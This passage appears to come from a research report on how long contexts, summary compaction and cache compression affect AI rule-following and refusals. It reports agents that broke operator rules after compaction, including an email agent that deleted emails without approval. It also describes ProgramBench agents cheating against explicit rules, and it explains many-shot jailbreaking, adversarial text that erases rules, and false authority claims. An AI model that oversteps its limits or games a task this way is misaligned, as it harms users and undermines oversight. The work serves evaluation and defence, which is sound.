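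A language model judged whether each summary still contained the rule. The agents broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions where it survived and in 38% of the 315 where it did not. These sessions come from five of the models and include an adversarial variant, in which an attacker placed text in the agent's context that made the rule more likely to disappear. The judge is less reliable than the program that scored violations. A keyword check agreed with the judge 83% of the time, and one of the three other judges Chen tried labelled every rule as missing.

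A direct experiment on GLM-5.1 gives better evidence about the cause. The model never broke the rule when it was visible in an uncompressed conversation of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that omitted it, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. Neither length nor the loss of other details can explain this result.

Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, so the results don't establish how often the rule disappears in practice. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule dropped from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The headline 30% is close to the 15-word result. Anthropic's example summary, at 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, is far longer than either limit, but it also has to cover far more work.

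In a larger run with five of the models, the estimated increase in violations was 37 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 43. This interval reflects chance variation between sessions. All the sessions repeat the same nine tasks, so the increase could fall outside the interval for other kinds of rules and requests.

### The model that writes the summary

An operator can use one model as the agent and a cheaper one to write the summaries. Chen tried all nine combinations of three models on the five tasks with company-specific rules. The table shows the percentage of violations, with 15 sessions per cell.

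| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

Chen's results indicate that violations depend on both the summarizer and the agent, although Chen concludes that they depend only on the summarizer. GLM looked safe in the main test, but as an agent it broke the rules in about half the sessions when it worked from another model's summary. With DeepSeek as the summarizer, the violation rate ranged from 33% for one agent to 93% for another. Averaged over the table, the rate ranges from 9% to 60% across summarizers and from 29% to 55% across agents.

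The harness also affects whether a model follows the rules. In 20 sessions with the summarizer from LangMem, a widely available software library, GLM broke the rules 70% of the time, though it had broken none after compaction in Chen's harness. A buffer in Microsoft's AutoGen that keeps only the newest messages always discarded the rule, and DeepSeek then broke it in all 20 sessions. A safety result for a model doesn't carry over to a different harness or summarizer.

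### Which rules disappear

Five of Chen's rules are arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit or a ban on emails in other languages. The other four are safety norms against actions that models already tend to refuse, such as disclosing a customer's social security number or deleting a production database. The per-task rates imply 52 violations in 105 sessions for the company policies and 5 in 84 for the safety norms.

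Summaries may well omit both kinds of rule, but compaction, like eviction, doesn't change what the model learned in safety training. After compaction, a model could therefore pass a standard refusal test even though it no longer follows the operator's own rules.

The effect of compaction also depends on where the rule appears. In a test with three models, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule came as a user instruction, 45 when it came from the agent's stored memory and 33 when it came from a tool. It caused no increase when the rule was in the system message, as one would expect if the harness never summarizes that message. A method that always keeps the oldest turn had no violations because Chen had put the rule in that turn, but it would not protect a rule that the user added halfway through.

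Evidence from real users points to a similar pattern. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied 44 coding sessions between users and an agent in which compaction had occurred. A language model found 269 constraints the users had stated, and a second step checked whether the next summary still contained them. The summaries lost 19% of the constraints overall. They lost only 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the limits on what to touch.

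Scoring with a judge model from another company gave an overall loss of 24.5% and confirmed that instructions and limits were lost much more often than requirements. Salle and colleagues suggest that summarizers keep what the agent needs to continue the task. That could leave out a limit such as an order not to touch one folder, because an agent can finish a program without knowing about it.

### Long runs by frontier agents

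Salle and colleagues also ran their own agents on long tasks, using one open-source harness, OpenCode. The agents had to reproduce research papers (PaperBench), rebuild a program without its source code (ProgramBench) or train a small language model (PostTrainBench). The researchers varied the compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At 160,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about 5 times per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times.

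The threshold made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. With only two runs per task and setting, the experiment could have missed small effects, and the PostTrainBench results were too variable to interpret. The experiment does show that an agent can go through many compactions and still work about as well as before.

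The summaries preserved the rules less well. ProgramBench's first message gives the agent three rules: do not copy the original program, do not use the internet, and submit only an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the request for the summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

Salle and colleagues attribute the increase to each summary building on the previous one, so a rule that one summary omits can't appear in the next. A change in the mix of models probably contributes too. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. Claude also compacted least often, so most of the later summaries come from the GPT models, which would raise the average number of omitted rules even if no model got worse.

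Claude Sonnet 5 counted the rules. One of the researchers labelled 110 summaries without seeing Claude's verdicts and mostly agreed with them. Where they differed, Claude had usually counted a rule that the researcher thought was missing, so the true losses may be slightly larger.

These tasks don't reveal the harm from compaction because the agent's progress is saved in files. The agent can reread its code after a summary, but the rules existed only in the conversation. A benchmark score can therefore stay level while the agent loses the rules it was supposed to follow.

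### Longer conversations, shorter memory

Wang and colleagues measured how the loss depends on length. They wrote 15 rules, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf", and added one to the first user message of a long conversation. The conversations came from everyday chats, agents using tools and agents doing online research. In the main test, each was about 100,000 tokens long, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the rule survived compaction. (A person who labelled 50 of the summaries agreed with it every time.)

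The reported average of 17% covers very different methods, including two that don't write summaries and kept almost nothing. The table gives the percentage of rules that survived with the other methods. The "plain" prompt, one of Anthropic's, asks for anything that would help continue the task. The "sectioned" prompt, from the OpenClaw agent, includes a heading for constraints and preferences.

| Summarizer | Prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
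|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Plain | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Plain | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Plain | 19 | 8 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Sectioned | 36 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 220,000 tokens | Plain | 54 | 26 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 220,000 tokens | Sectioned | 88 | 98 | 7 |

GPT-5.4-mini kept far more rules than the open-weight models, even though its conversations were twice as long. The chat column is the least realistic because Wang and colleagues built each of those conversations by joining about 128 separate chats, and a summarizer might reasonably treat an instruction from the first chat as out of date. The research conversations for the open-weight models needed no joining, and most of the rules in them still disappeared.

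Summaries preserved rules much better when conversations were shorter. In the tool-use setting, up to about 90% of rules survived at 10,000 tokens. With gpt-oss-120b and the sectioned prompt, 59% survived at 50,000 tokens and 36% at 100,000. Summaries grew only from 533 to 631 tokens as conversations grew from 10,000 to 100,000, so each summary token had to cover about 19 tokens of conversation at the short end and 158 at the long end. At 100,000 tokens, the same summarizer also kept more rules from the last user message (80%) than from the middle of the conversation (57%).

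This seems to favour compacting early, but that means compacting more often, which gives a rule more chances to disappear. If each compaction independently keeps a rule with probability p, the rule survives k compactions with probability $p^k$. When p is 90%, the chance of surviving ten compactions is 35%, almost the same as the 36% for a single compaction at 100,000 tokens. The independence assumption is crude, and Wang and colleagues measured only single compactions. Chen repeated compaction, and violations rose from 0% to 78% after four rounds.

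The researchers also collected 126 constraints that people had written in real software bug reports, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them, compared with 81% in Salle and colleagues' coding sessions. The summaries in those sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and many of the constraints described the product itself, a kind that summaries tend to keep. The gap is too large for a single loss rate to apply to compaction in general.

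### Whether lost rules lead to violations

A rule missing from the summary can do harm only if its absence changes what the agent does. Wang and colleagues tested this with an email agent running gpt-oss-120b, based on a reported incident in which an OpenClaw agent deleted a user's emails after compaction. The agent had to suggest which of 460 emails to delete, but not delete any until told to. After compaction at 100,000 tokens, it received a message such as "Keep going." It deleted no emails before compaction, but deleted some afterwards in 30 of 100 sessions.

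The 100 sessions came from 20 summaries, each continued in five ways, so the effective sample is smaller than 100. According to the published totals, the agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the rule (37%) and 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13. A summary may also cause harm by misstating the task. One described the task as deleting promotional emails, although the user had asked only for suggestions.

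In their larger test, models chose between a compliant and a non-compliant action. In the tool-use setting, gpt-oss-120b chose the compliant action 65% of the time with the full conversation, including the rule, and 59% of the time after compaction with the plain prompt. When the rule was placed right after the summary, the model chose it 98% of the time. Most of the failure was therefore already present at 100,000 tokens without compaction, in line with other evidence that models follow visible rules less reliably in long contexts. Qwen3-30B did better after compaction (60%) than with the full conversation (46%).

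The drop in compliance was clearer when gpt-oss-120b could write freely and call tools. On the six rules that suited this format, it complied 73% of the time with the full conversation and 32% after compaction, barely above the 28% it reached when nobody had stated the rule.

For frontier agents on long tasks, the evidence on whether summaries cause rule-breaking is inconclusive. Salle and colleagues write that cheating in their ProgramBench runs began before the first compaction, which would mean the summaries did not cause it. Their more detailed results support this only for Claude Opus 4.6, where cheating began that early in 10 of 12 rule-breaking runs, compared with 1 of 11 for GPT-5.4 and none of 10 for GPT-5.3-Codex. In 15 of the 21 GPT runs, the latest summary had omitted the rule that the agent then broke. But the GPT models' summaries omit most rules anyway, so this is weak evidence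 that the omissions led to the cheating.

A better comparison uses only the 60 ProgramBench runs that were clean until their first compaction. With each rule counted once after each compaction, the agents broke 23 of 3,940 missing rules (0.6%) and 3 of 1,040 surviving ones (0.3%). In the real coding sessions, they violated 7 of the 24 missing constraints that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 surviving ones (19%). Violations were more common for missing rules in both cases, as expected, but both differences could be due to chance (p = 0.33 and p = 0.28). The ProgramBench figures are compatible with anything from a slight decrease to roughly a sevenfold increase in the odds of a violation when a rule is missing. Salle and colleagues make no causal claim.

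These low rates don't contradict Chen's 38%. The extra violations from compaction are roughly

$$d \times r \times (v_{\text{lost}} - v_{\text{kept}})$$

where d is the share of rules lost, r is the chance that a lost rule becomes relevant again, and the v's are violation rates for relevant rules. In Chen's sessions, 78% of rules disappeared and every session ended with a request to break the rule, so the result is 0.78 × 1 × 0.38, or about 30%. In the real coding sessions, 19% disappeared, half of those became relevant again, and the violation rates differed by about 10 percentage points, which gives roughly 1% of constraints. That last difference is itself uncertain, so the true figure could be zero or several times larger. Chen's experiment is good evidence that a lost rule can cause a violation when the occasion arises, but it cannot show how often this happens in ordinary use.

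### Keeping the rules out of the summary

The simplest remedy is to ask the summarizer to preserve the user's rules. When Wang and colleagues added such an instruction to the plain prompt, retention in the chat setting rose from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3-30B, so most of the rules were still lost. On AWS, an operator's own instructions replace the default prompt completely, so supplying only a line about rules would remove the default prompt's requests for other information.

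Storing the rules separately works much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and add any lasting rule to a list. The harness then placed the list after the summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the rules, and compliance on the two-choice questions rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Reading all the user messages in a 100,000-token conversation took at most 13 seconds.

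Chen's version, called constraint pinning, keeps the rules in a protected buffer, inserts them word for word after every compaction and checks that they are still in force. The inserted text is about 47 tokens long. Violations fell to 0% in all seven models, as expected, since the agents had never broken a visible rule. Pinning did not make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was just part of the conversation.

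Both methods depend on recognizing what counts as a rule. Pinning needs a rule that the harness can quote, so it misses unstated expectations. The small model reads only user messages, so it would miss a policy that the agent found in a file. Its published procedure also adds rules to the list but never removes them. If a user says "wait for my approval" and later gives it, the old rule stays next to the summary and the agent has to work out which one applies.

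Models can also make the reverse mistake and accept a false cancellation. In Chen's tests, a recent message that falsely claimed the operator's authority to withdraw a pinned rule led to violations in 17% of 60 sessions. Labelling the rule as one that only the operator could change reduced this to 10%, a difference of four sessions. Chen argues that a model can't reliably verify authority from text alone and that genuine changes need a separate channel. The harness could also enforce some rules itself instead of leaving the decision to the model. The deletion tool in the email experiment had no approval step, and adding one would have prevented unapproved deletions whatever the summary had left out.

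## Predicting safety beyond the tested length

No team can test a model at every length and cache setting its users will encounter, so teams have to infer the untested cases from the tested ones. The best basis is a curve that fits the results at the measured lengths, with good reason to expect it to continue past them. The weaker assumption that the rate of unsafe behaviour never falls as the context grows would also help, because one clean result at a million tokens would then cover every shorter context with the same kind of content.

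### The many-shot power law

The best-known curve relating prompt length to harmful answers comes from many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* on models from 2023, including Claude 2.0, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Against Claude 2.0, the attack failed with five examples and worked consistently with 256. On requests for help with malicious acts, the rate of harmful answers had still not levelled off at nearly 70,000 tokens.

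With few examples, harmful answers are too rare to count reliably. The researchers therefore also measured the negative log-probability of a harmful answer, which falls as the answer becomes more likely. Averaged over many requests, with n examples in the prompt, it followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})\right] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly additional examples lower the curve, and K is the curve's lower limit. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic. Ordinary tasks such as quiz questions gave curves of the same form, which suggests that the attack exploits the model's general ability to learn from examples.

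Safety training raised C but did not reduce α, whether it used supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The same happened when Anil and colleagues trained models specifically to resist attacks with up to ten examples, then tested the fine-tuned ones with up to 30. The trained models looked safer on short prompts, but adding examples still reduced that safety at the same rate.

To see what this means for longer contexts, suppose that K is zero and that the model is safe as long as the curve stays above some threshold T. Then

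$$C\,n^{-\alpha} \ge T \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \le \left(\frac{C}{T}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

If α is 0.5, doubling C quadruples the number of examples the model can withstand, and a context window four times larger cancels the gain. Anil and colleagues report that the largest context windows grew from roughly 4,000 to 10 million tokens during 2023, a factor of 2,500. To keep pace at that value of α, safety training would have had to raise C by a factor of 50. Doubling C multiplies the safe number of examples by 16 if α is 0.25, but only by 2 if α is 1. Larger models tended to have larger values of α, so the same increase in C would protect them less.

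The researchers accept that a higher C might be enough for a product with a fixed context window, but they doubt it is a lasting solution, because combining the attack with other jailbreaks can lower the starting level again. A floor K above the threshold would protect a model at any length, but training did not noticeably change K.

The curve also doesn't directly predict V(n, c), the rate of unsafe behaviour that an operator needs to know, because it gives the probability of particular harmful answers rather than of any harmful answer. Converting one into the other requires finding the level at which harmful answers start to appear.

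### Whether the curve still holds

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found that fine-tuning can change how quickly harmful answers become more likely as attack examples are added to the prompt. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on a mixture of about 4,000 normal conversations and attacks that ended in an appropriate response. After training, adding examples no longer made harmful answers more likely on three of four sets of attacks. On the fourth, it still did, but more slowly. With 48 examples from the fourth set in the prompt, judges rated about 55% of the original model's answers as appropriate, compared with 98% of the trained model's.

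This is good evidence that training can flatten the curve over the lengths it covers, but not that the curve stays flat at greater lengths. The tests stopped at 48 harmful examples, while the training attacks contained up to 49 (65 in a set about insults). Anil and colleagues tested at up to three times their training length. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference in results to the greater variety of formats in their own training data, but whether the tests went beyond the training length may also matter.

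They also estimated that harmful answers begin when the average negative log-probability per token falls to about 1.0. They predicted that with longer prompts, the fine-tuned model would reach this level on the fourth set at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens.

The prediction depends heavily on the threshold because the measure falls so slowly. The published figures imply that its logarithm was 0.03 at 48 examples and fell by about 0.011 with each doubling. At that rate, the logarithm would reach zero, equivalent to the threshold of 1.0, after 2.7 doublings, or at about 320 examples. But in another condition with the same requests, 99% of the original model's answers were still appropriate even though its value had fallen to −0.06. If −0.06 is the threshold, the fine-tuned model would reach it only after 8.2 doublings, or at about 14,000 examples. This would move the predicted failure point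 from about 40,000 tokens to nearly 2 million.

The predicted failure at 32,000 tokens could be tested directly. Ackerman and Panickssery give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens, but Llama 3.1 models accept up to 128,000.

The choice of curve also adds uncertainty. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared four formulas on small models trained on artificial data. They fitted each formula to all the points, and separately to only the first 5% to predict the rest. The table gives the typical error as a fraction of the average measured value.

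| Formula | Error when fitted to all points | Error when predicting from the first 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 |

All four formulas fitted the full data about equally well, but when they had to extrapolate from the first 5% of it, their errors differed by more than a factor of two. This is comparable to testing up to 50,000 tokens and predicting up to a million. On real models with up to 405 billion parameters, the average error was about 0.16 for every formula, even without extrapolation. Arora and colleagues also left out the last 10% of each context window because many models deteriorated there, so their results don't cover the full range for an operator who wants to use the whole window.

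The formulas also disagree about what safety training achieves. In the Bayesian version, the model behaves as if it were weighing whether the text calls for harmful or acceptable behaviour, and each example multiplies the odds of the harmful option by a constant factor r (which combines several of the formula's parameters):

$$\text{odds}_n = \text{odds}_0 \times r^{\,n}$$

If training divides the starting odds by F, the attacker needs ln F / ln r more examples to reach the same odds as before. With r = 1.1, the attacker needs about 7 more examples if training halves the starting odds and about 72 more if it reduces them a thousandfold, whether the model originally withstood 10 examples or 10,000. Under the power law, raising C multiplies the safe number of examples. A team could fit both formulas to the same short tests and reach very different conclusions about how much protection its training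 will provide in a larger window.

Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. The tuned model started with lower odds of harmful behaviour, but enough examples still overcame this advantage. This agrees with the finding that standard safety training changes the starting point more than the rate of learning.

Other studies found less regular curves. *Compromesso! Italian Many-Shot Jailbreaks Undermine the Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reports the same general trend in Italian, with diminishing returns and wide confidence intervals. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found that attack success on open-weight models often peaked early, dropped, and rose again near the maximum length of 128,000 tokens. Risk can therefore fall as length increases, and a team that extrapolated from tests ending during the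 drop would have missed the later rise.

Similar caution applies to power laws for repeated jailbreak attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) notes that Llama 3 8B does not follow the power law that fits several other models. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) shows that the curve for a finite set of prompts departs from the power law once the hardest prompt dominates the result. With more prompts, this happens after more attempts, so the size of the test set limits how far the curve can be extrapolated.

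Most of the evidence on many-shot attacks comes from models released in 2023 and 2024. It shows how extrapolation can go wrong, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many examples a current frontier model would withstand.

### Changes without a reliable curve

Other effects of length are even harder to extrapolate. In the padding experiments with agents, refusals rose with length in some models, fell in others, and in GPT-4.1-nano rose and then fell. A curve fitted to a few such points would describe one model with one kind of filler, and there is no reason to expect the same shape with other models or fillers.

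Safety can also change suddenly as compression increases. Xu and colleagues found that Gemma-2-9B lost 0.2% of its refusals with a 4-bit cache, 0.8% with 3 bits and 91.8% with 2 bits. The two small losses gave no useful warning of the collapse at 2 bits. A simple statistical model might assume that a refusal fails when normally distributed noise exceeds a fixed margin, and that the noise grows in proportion to the rounding step. Fitted to the 4-bit result, this model predicts a 9% loss at 3 bits, more than ten times too high. Fitted to the 3-bit result, it predicts a 15% loss at 2 bits, about six times too low.

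Compaction and fixed-budget eviction start only above a set length, so an operator can know where some changes will occur. Tests below that length cannot reveal the effects of either method, so the operator should test both below and above it.

### The missing joint test

Studies of cache compression have mostly measured refusals on short prompts. *AnchorKV*, for example, uses long texts only to check that the compressed model remains useful. The long-context safety benchmarks, LongSafety and LongSafetyBench, do not test cache compression. Each group of studies therefore covers only one of two conditions, long context and cache compression, that a deployed model may face together.

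Direct evidence on how context length and compression together affect refusals comes mainly from the two small filler experiments already described. Xu and colleagues tested 4-bit caches, and Chen, Zhou and colleagues tested eviction. Neither experiment used more than about 8,000 tokens of filler, far short of the lengths at which compression saves operators the most memory.

Xu and colleagues also tested conversations in which the user builds trust, changes the context or asks for role-play. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen2.5-7B lost 75% of its refusals in these conversations. Mistral-7B lost none, although it had lost 15.2% on single requests. The conversations differ from the single requests in both content and number of turns, so the comparison can't separate their effects. It suggests that adding turns to a conversation with a compressed model won't always increase the measured loss.

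Compaction is a partial exception to the gap, since it normally happens only in long contexts and several studies have measured it there. But those studies mainly tested whether models followed rules from the conversation, not whether they refused dangerous requests.

Joint tests do exist for accuracy, and their results are concerning. *A Simple Plug-in for Improving Eviction-Based KV Cache Compression* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on RULER, a set of long-context tasks, with several eviction methods, including KVzip. These are the scores for the full cache and for KVzip at a compression setting of 0.90.

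| Cache | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 85.66 | 80.16 |
| KVzip | 67.26 | 45.42 |
| Loss from compression | 18.40 | 34.74 |

Doubling the length nearly doubled the loss from compression. An operator who added the separate effects of length and compression, starting from the 64,000-token results, would have predicted a score of about 62, but the actual score was 45. The experiment did not measure safety, and a model that reads less accurately might become either more or less safe.

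Other accuracy studies could be a starting point for the missing safety test. *KVDiagnosis* (2026) compares eight compression methods from five families and notes that a final task score doesn't show what changed when a correct answer becomes wrong. *VQKV* (2026) covers several methods on long-context tasks but truncates the text to 32,000 tokens.

*The risk of KV cache compression* (2026) tests Qwen3-32B on questions about texts of 128,000 to 2 million words, with about 95% compression. Keeping a random sample of the cache worked about as well as the other methods, with overlapping standard errors. However, the full-cache baseline used shortened texts whenever the originals exceeded the model's context window, so in those cases the model processed less text than the stated length.

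A safety version of these experiments would replace the accuracy questions with harmful and harmless requests and run each request in all four combinations of length and cache.

### What a grid of tests would cost

The number of prompts a team needs depends on how small a failure rate it wants to rule out. If each prompt independently produces an unsafe answer with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one failure in N prompts is $1 - (1-p)^N$, the same formula as for repeated jailbreak attempts.

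In an example from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), an attacker with a 1% success rate per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts and a 98% chance in 400. Similarly, a model that fails on 1% of prompts has a 95% chance of failing at least once in a 300-prompt safety test, so a team that sees no failures can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1% for prompts of that kind. After N prompts with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/N.

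This assumes a perfect judge. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as harmful, the chance of at least one false alarm in 300 safe answers is also 95%, so someone needs to read the flagged answers. If the judge detects only 80% of harmful answers, flagging none of 300 answers limits the true rate to about 1.25% instead of 1%.

A grid with five lengths, three positions for the request and four cache settings (such as the full cache, quantization, eviction and merging) has 60 combinations, each with 300 prompts. At an illustrative price of $4 per million input tokens, the cost is as follows.

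| Context length | Prompts | Input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 3,600 | 29 million | $115 |
| 32,000 | 3,600 | 115 million | $461 |
| 128,000 | 3,600 | 461 million | $1,843 |
| 512,000 | 3,600 | 1.84 billion | $7,373 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,600 | 3.60 billion | $14,400 |
| Total | 18,000 | 6.05 billion | $24,192 |

This is affordable for companies that develop or serve large models and for many research groups. The longest context accounts for 60% of the cost, so stopping at 512,000 tokens would reduce the total to under $10,000. The total excludes the cost of generating and judging the answers, but those steps involve far less text if the answers are short.

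The true cost could be higher because customers of a commercial service usually cannot choose how it stores the cache, so an outside team would need to run an open-weight model itself. At a million tokens, the full cache of Qwen3.6-27B takes 66 GB, which leaves too little room on an 80 GB chip for the model's weights. The team would need several chips for the baseline, even if the compressed versions fit on fewer.

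Reusing the same long text could reduce the computation needed. If the text comes before the request, the server can process it once and then add each of the 300 requests separately. But all 300 results would depend on that one text, so finding no failures would be weak evidence of safety with other texts. If the request comes first, the server can't reuse the processed text, because the text's cache entries depend on the request.

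Even the full grid would leave uncertainty about interactions. In the opening hypothetical example, the interaction was 8 percentage points, and with 300 separate prompts per condition, its margin of error would be about 5.5 points. The team would probably detect an 8-point interaction but could easily miss one of 3 or 4 points.

The team should also avoid relying on a single clean result. If the true failure rate were 1% in all 60 combinations, about three of them would still show no failures by chance. A consistent pattern across neighbouring lengths would be more convincing.

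### Agent runs, natural text and rare failures

Agent runs cost more than static prompts because each step uses all the context accumulated so far. Suppose an agent reaches a million tokens in 200 equal steps, and the server reprocesses the whole context at each step. One run then uses about 100 million input tokens and costs about $400. At one cache setting, 300 runs would cost about $120,000, compared with $1,200 for 300 static prompts of a million tokens. A server that keeps the cache between steps avoids most of the reprocessing, but the team still has to build the tools and tasks and wait for the steps to run in sequence.

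Agent runs are also harder to compare. If compression changes one early action, the agent receives a different tool result, and the rest of the context differs from the full-cache run. A later failure may come from the compressed cache, the different text or both. Replaying a fixed history and comparing only the next action would separate these causes, but it would not show how small mistakes accumulate.

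Natural texts long enough for these tests are also hard to collect and check. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or eight novels of the length used in LongSafetyBench. Giving each of 300 prompts a different text that long would require about 2,400 novels, or as much text from documents, conversations and agent logs. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 50 hours to read a single prompt and check whether any passage makes the request more or less dangerous. Generated filler avoids this work, but padding experiments have shown that models respond differently to random tokens, fiction and related articles.

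Even static tests become expensive when failures are rare. Lowering the limit on the failure rate from 1% to 0.01% requires about 30,000 clean results per combination instead of 300. The grid would then use about 600 billion tokens and cost $2.4 million. At a failure rate of 0.01%, a service that handles millions of long requests could still give hundreds of unsafe answers.

Testers can partly avoid this problem by using log-probabilities to detect changes in the likelihood of harmful answers that are too rare to appear in a sample. However, some services do not provide the necessary access, which is why Anil and colleagues could not include Google DeepMind's models in that part of their study. The method also measures only the harmful answers that testers have chosen in advance, so a model could become more likely to give a different dangerous answer undetected.

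## Testing the configuration that users are served

Even a complete grid of tests is of limited use if the operator serves the model in a different configuration. A production server performs more operations on the cache than a research script does, and a safety team needs to know which of these extra steps can change the model's answers.

### Exact and lossy serving steps

| Step | What the server does | Should the output change? |
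|---|---|---|
| Paging | Stores the cache in small blocks of fixed size | No |
| Exact prefix reuse | Reuses the cache of an identical opening | No |
| Full offloading | Moves the cache to ordinary memory and brings all of it back before use | No |
| Selective reading | Keeps every entry but reads only the blocks that seem relevant | It may |
| Approximate reuse | Reuses the cache of a passage that first appeared after different text | It may |
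| Quantization, eviction and merging | Rounds, deletes or combines entries | It may |
| Compaction | Summarizes or clears older text | It may |

A compression method's usual name doesn't always show whether it can change the model's output. *FlexiCache*, by Takbir, Alikhani and colleagues, reduces GPU memory use by up to 70% by offloading much of the cache to ordinary memory, and it deletes nothing. But the model reads only the highest-ranked blocks at each step, so its output can change. They report 99% of the original accuracy. Because the whole cache is kept, the model can return to a rule it had stopped reading when that rule becomes relevant, which is impossible after eviction. However, three quarters of the attention heads update their selection of blocks only every 16 tokens, and a model often needs fewer tokens than that to begin a refusal.

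Approximate reuse carries a different risk because a passage's keys and values depend on the text before it. Entries computed for a document on its own do not reflect an operator's rule that now precedes the document.

Even the exact steps rarely reproduce an answer word for word. Computers round as they add, so the order of additions affects the last digits, and that order depends on how many requests the server is processing together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers when run 1,000 times on the same prompt, always taking the most likely token. All 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Fixing the order of additions made all 1,000 answers match, but a separate speed test then took at least 42 seconds instead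 of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode in the serving program SGLang as well.

This noise probably matters little for a model that refuses in its first few words, but it matters more for reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences early in a chain of reasoning can change the rest of it, and that the number and type of GPUs also affect responses. Testers have to measure this noise before they can attribute a changed answer to compression.

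Some compression methods from the research literature are hard to run on production servers. Mao and colleagues point out that the standard attention software never stores the scores that H2O needs, and that a paged server can free a block of about 16 tokens only when the whole block is empty. In their example, deleting 14,400 of 16,000 tokens leaves 1,600 scattered over about 1,000 blocks. If the remaining tokens are randomly distributed, each block has a 0.9^16, or about 19%, chance of being empty, so deleting 90% of the tokens frees only about 19% of the memory. Repacking the remaining tokens solves this but requires extra engineering. Operators can switch on an FP8 cache in vLLM much more easily, so the FP8 losses in Qwen2.5-7B are more relevant to deployment than most results for H2O.

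### A routing fault that evaluations missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One fault, which began on 5 August, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which were configured for an upcoming context window of one million tokens.

The fault initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent more short requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some had many messages misrouted, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and completed the rollout on all platforms by 18 September.

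This fault concerned the quality of answers, not refusals, and Anthropic does not explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers. The incident is therefore not evidence that length or cache compression weakened safety. It does show that a developer can serve an unintended configuration for a month despite running benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its checks failed. The evaluations were noisy and did not capture the problems that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. The three faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to the load-balancing change.

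An average over all servers would also hide a safety fault. Suppose a model behaves unsafely in 1% of cases on the right servers and 10% on the wrong ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate rises only to 1.07%. Even with 16% misrouted, it is 2.44%. With 0.8% misrouted, a test of 300 prompts sent at random would reach the wrong servers only two or three times. Testing each group of servers separately avoids this problem. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems.

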